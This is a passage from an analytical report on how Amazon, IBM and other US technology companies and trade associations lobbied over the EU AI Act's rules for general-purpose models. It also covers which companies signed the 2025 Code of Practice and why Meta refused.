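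Amazon draws stronger conclusions from two other results, which it used to call on governments to cut compliance costs and harmonise standards across countries. It reports that businesses unsure about regulation plan to invest 28% less in AI than those that understand it. But a company with little interest in AI has less reason to study the law, so low investment could just as well explain the uncertainty. Businesses also estimated that 40% of their IT spending goes on compliance, but this covers compliance in general and cannot be the cost of the AI Act, most of which did not yet apply.

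The next edition surveyed 17,000 businesses. Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI* says that firms must navigate "27 different regulatory frameworks" to grow across Europe, and puts compliance at 42% of technology spending. The AI Act is a single law for the whole EU, so the first claim, applied to the Act, is at most a complaint about enforcement. Amazon also has a commercial interest in compliance, as its 2025 brochure promotes "Compliance as a Service", which includes automated compliance reports for customers.

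### Global rules and the Digital Omnibus

Amazon has also asked for more uniform rules beyond Europe. In July 2024, ten days before the Act entered into force, its general counsel David Zapolsky called for "global alignment on responsible AI measures", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI*. He wanted to protect American prosperity and security, and gave as examples watermarks on AI-made images, documentation for customers, and cooperation through a US government consortium. These examples suggest he meant voluntary measures and shared standards more than a worldwide version of the EU's law. In the 2025 brochure, Amazon asked the EU to adopt international standards.

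Amazon appears to have said nothing publicly in its own name about the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The day before, Amazon told the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, that it would welcome changes to the GDPR that make it easier to train AI and simplify reporting. The published minutes of that meeting do not mention the AI Act (EDPS, 2026).

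That request is hard to reconcile with the 2025 brochure, in which Amazon wanted the Commission to issue clear GDPR guidelines "without reopening the regulation itself", because reopening it would create more legal uncertainty. Amazon preferred better application of existing law to new legislation, but evidently not when changing the law would help it train its models.

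## How other US companies argued, and who signed the Code of Practice

During the dispute over general-purpose AI in 2022 and 2023, the large US developers had to decide whether they wanted the AI Act to cover models at all. Like IBM in 2021, most wanted the law to place duties on whoever puts a model to a risky use, and few or none on whoever trains it. They differed more in tone, in how heavily they lobbied and in what they did once the rules for models were law. These differences make IBM and Amazon look like supporters of the Act beside Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI, whose chief executive once talked of leaving Europe.

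### The 2022 campaign to keep general-purpose AI out

In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed requirements for general-purpose AI, which the Commission's draft had left out. Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to the providers of such systems. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that draws on freedom of information requests, is the source of this quotation. Its conclusions need some caution, but it quotes the companies' papers directly. In one of these papers, from July 2022, Google argued that general-purpose systems are not themselves high-risk and that their makers would find the duties on data, human oversight and transparency difficult or impossible to meet.

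Microsoft sent an open letter to the Czech presidency, which succeeded the French presidency. The company saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, and argued that nobody can meet the high-risk requirements without knowing what a tool is for. This is partly right, since nobody can list everything that could go wrong with a model that has thousands of uses. But a developer can still document and secure the model, so the argument counts against the high-risk duties, not all duties.

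OpenAI made its case in a seven-page white paper in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reports that the company did not consider its GPT-3 model high-risk "by itself", though it accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. OpenAI asked legislators to:

- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work;
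- let providers update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first;
- exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person then reviews.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a later exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI" on the last point. IBM had asked for narrower treatment of employment software a year earlier, so OpenAI cannot take sole credit for the exemption. Leufer also objected to the paper's long account of OpenAI's own safety measures, which he took as a request to trust the company to regulate itself. OpenAI answered that EU policymakers had asked for the overview and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

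In the same month, BSA (2022), a trade association for business software companies, led a statement by ten associations that urged the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. They argued that including general-purpose AI in the Act would overturn the risk-based approach and place "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI. In a passage that Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022) quotes, they also warned that the French text would bind open-source developers at every stage of development, even those who never put a product on the market. This was their best point, and the final Act does lighten the duties for open models.

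The European Digital SME Alliance, whose members include small companies the campaign claimed to protect, disagreed with the campaign. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who runs the alliance, said large technology companies had approached some of its small member firms to sign. The alliance advised them not to, because if model developers had no duties, the small companies that build on their models would have to do all the compliance work.

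In November 2022 the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) made many of the same arguments as IBM's 2021 submission. *AI Act updated position* (2022) called for the OECD's definition of AI, a shorter list of high-risk uses, flexible requirements, self-assessment, and freedom for providers and customers to divide duties by contract. AmCham EU also opposed any duties for general-purpose AI tools. Under its proposed test, a system would be high-risk only if it made or significantly influenced decisions that involved actual risks to health, safety or rights. The final Act has an OECD-style definition, self-assessment for most uses and an exemption for narrow tasks. AmCham EU's clear defeat, like IBM's, was on general-purpose AI models, whose providers do have duties under the Act.

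### From exclusion to a narrower set of duties

By early 2023 the campaign seemed to have worked. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) concluded that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results", since Parliament and Council had both put off the question. But ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI famous, and in June Parliament voted for duties on foundation models, which the companies then tried to narrow.

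Microsoft adapted fastest. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's summary of its September 2023 recommendations, Microsoft welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach" but wanted to delete the references to independent experts and exempt models that are not on the market. By 13 October it was arguing for rules on only the most capable models. Google first asked for rules on the most capable models when someone deploys them for high-risk uses, then urged negotiators to reject the planned top tier. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. All three companies objected to disclosing copyrighted training material.

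The final Act is closest to Microsoft's position, because its heaviest duties apply only to the most capable models. It does not limit duties as much as Microsoft wanted, since providers of less capable models must also publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy.

The associations issued two more joint statements that autumn. CCIA Europe, which represents large and mostly American technology companies, led the first, the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, published the second with five other groups less than two weeks before the political agreement.

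| Date | Signatories | Request on general-purpose AI | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2022 | Ten associations, led by BSA | Leave it out | Refused |
| November 2022 | AmCham EU | No duties for tools without a particular purpose | Refused for models |
| 29 September 2023 | 15 associations, led by CCIA Europe | Cover it only in high-risk uses | Refused |
| | | Let developers forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability | Partly met: a supplier that rules out such uses need not help a customer who ignores this |
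| 27 November 2023 | Six associations, including BSA, CCIA Europe and DOT Europe | No "high impact" class with criteria unconnected to risk | Refused |
| | | No extra copyright rules | Refused |
| | | A formal way for model providers to pass on information | Met in Article 53 |

By November 2023 the associations had stopped asking for exclusion. They wanted any measure of a model's capability to be based on scientific consensus, and they wanted industry and other experts to help shape the rules. The EU later drew up the Code of Practice with similar outside input.

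No company signed any of these statements in its own name, but IBM and Amazon were both connected to them. IBM was a member of BSA, which led the 2022 letter. *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* (Stieffatre) lists Amazon among the companies CCIA Europe represents. *Information Technology Industry Council Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Inside Privacy) names Amazon as a member of ITI, which signed both 2023 statements. Amazon also sponsored Allied for Startups, a network that signed the BSA letter, although the network says its sponsors have no vote on its positions.

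A company may not agree with everything its association publishes. IBM's own position was still close, because its 2021 clause on pre-trained models would have exempted the same developers. There is no comparable text from Amazon, so its associations' statements are only weak evidence of what it wanted.

### Altman's remark about leaving Europe

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the harshest-sounding statement of the period in London in May 2023. According to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*, he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act, but that there were "technical limits to what's possible" and it would cease operating if it could not comply. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) also reports that Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market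 commissioner, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, expected reason to prevail.

Altman's remark was conditional and short-lived, but it pressured legislators during a negotiation, and neither IBM nor Amazon appears to have said anything like it. Earlier that month, however, Altman had urged the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, while IBM opposed any licensing regime.

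In an equally blunt open letter, 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" for companies that develop or use foundation models. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*, another joint statement from November 2023, said that Europe needed companies able to lead in AI by using such models.

### Meetings and money

Meeting records show differences in how much the companies lobbied more clearly than budgets do. Schyns counted 1,012 lobby meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament reported by mid-January 2023. Google had 28, Microsoft 14 and Meta 10. IBM and Amazon were not among the ten most frequent visitors, so each had at most nine. OpenAI arrived later and had seven meetings in 2023, up to mid-October.

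These counts are incomplete. Most members did not have to report their meetings, and their assistants, who often draft the amendments, never had to. A company's count also excludes meetings held by the associations it belongs to, such as DOT Europe, which had nine.

Lobbying budgets are less informative about the Act, because a declaration covers everything an organisation lobbies the EU about, from competition law to data protection. Even a company's own total would not show what it spent on the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* found that, as of February 2025, the 162 companies and associations declaring more than €1 million a year spent at least €343 million between them. The figures come from the EU's Transparency Register, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025). The technology sector's declared spending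 rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023.

### What the Code asks of a signatory

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are short and fairly abstract. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to turn them into concrete steps, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its three chapters:

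- **Transparency** has a standard form in which a provider documents its model.
- **Copyright** sets out practical measures for the copyright policy that Article 53 requires.
- **Safety and Security** describes how to manage systemic risks under Article 55, and is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models.

A company that signs the Code commits to following its measures. It can then show that it complies with the Act by following them, but not by signing alone. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

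The companies had also lobbied over the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that in early 2025 Meta's top lobbyist ruled out signing without significant changes, and that Google cast doubt on its participation. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter against the Code.

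On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced the first signatories. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Kroet) lists Amazon, IBM, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. The Commission has since revised the list, which now has 21 full signatories, including all five companies but not Meta. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

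### Meta's refusal

Eight days after the Code came out, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign it. He said the Code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that go far beyond the scope of the Act (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also argued that it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt the European companies that build on them.

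The usual answer is that refusing to sign the Code changes little. In *Meta won’t sign EU’s AI Code, but who will?*, Gry Hasselbalch, a scholar of AI ethics, told Kroet and Hess that Meta has to comply with the Act anyway and that signing is "just a formality". The first point is correct, and it weakens Kaplan's warning about European development, since a company cannot escape the Act's own burdens by staying out of the Code.

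Signing the Code commits a company to a particular list of measures. A company that doesn't sign can choose its own measures and argue that they are enough, but Kroet reports that it can expect more inspections. By not signing, Meta kept more freedom over how to comply but had less certainty about what regulators would accept.

Kaplan's complaint about scope has some basis. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but it does not say that outsiders must take part. Microsoft had lobbied against independent experts in 2023, and the Code revived the issue by including measures on external evaluation. But the Code is voluntary, so a company that thinks a measure goes beyond the law can decline to sign, as Meta did, or sign only one chapter, as xAI did. Kaplan's point gives Meta a reason not to sign, but it does not show that the Code imposes unlawful duties on anyone.

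Google had similar worries but signed. It warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could chill AI development in Europe. It found the final version better than the first, and promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate. OpenAI had already said it would sign, and urged Europe to "empower" its innovators when it did so. Amazon declined to comment a week before the deadline.

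### What signing cost IBM and Amazon

The safety chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, so signing commits some companies to much more than others. It probably committed IBM to little, because its Granite models are probably too small to reach the 10^25 threshold, and nothing suggests that the Commission has designated one despite their size. In practice, IBM took on the transparency and copyright chapters, which cover matters the Act already regulates. Because Granite is open, the Act itself may not require the full documentation.

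Amazon's case is less clear because the company does not appear to have published the size of its Nova models or the computing it used to train them. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would cross the threshold at about 111 billion parameters, a size well within Amazon's reach. In 2023 the think tank The Future Society estimated that about ten providers, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would fall into the top tier that negotiators were then discussing. That estimate predates Nova, and the tier differed from the one in the final Act. Amazon's tests of Nova Premier for dangerous capabilities are consistent with its being a systemic-risk model, but companies can also run such tests voluntarily.

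If any Nova model does qualify, Amazon accepted far more by signing than IBM did. Google and OpenAI, which train some of the most capable models, certainly accepted more than IBM. IBM's signature is therefore weak evidence that it was more willing than its rivals to accept regulation. Meta's refusal to sign is stronger evidence of resistance, because The Future Society expected Meta to be in the top tier too.

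### When the association is harsher than its members

On the day the Code appeared, three weeks before Amazon and Google signed it, their association, CCIA Europe, said that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" and left signatories worse off than companies that did not sign. It called the safety measures too prescriptive, citing external evaluations as an example. It also said the copyright chapter had got worse, and objected to the chapter's complaint procedures, requirements for search engines and vague plans for new ways to opt out of AI training.

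Some of these complaints apply poorly to Amazon, because it had already used outside evaluators for Nova Premier and the search engine requirements matter far more to Google. CCIA Europe also complained that the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on how to apply the rules. The Commission did so eight days later, about two weeks before the duties began.

BSA was much milder. It welcomed better protection of trade secrets, more flexibility and closer alignment with the Act, and mainly asked for more time to comply. Its members include IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's signature is better evidence of what Amazon would accept than the statement from its association, CCIA Europe, but Amazon also benefits if the association wins a lighter Code.

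Trade associations again spoke up on the Digital Omnibus on AI, while IBM and Amazon apparently stayed silent. In a joint letter in 2026, BSA, CCIA Europe, AmCham EU, DOT Europe and other associations told EU policymakers that the simplification efforts were "essential" to a smooth and predictable implementation of the Act.
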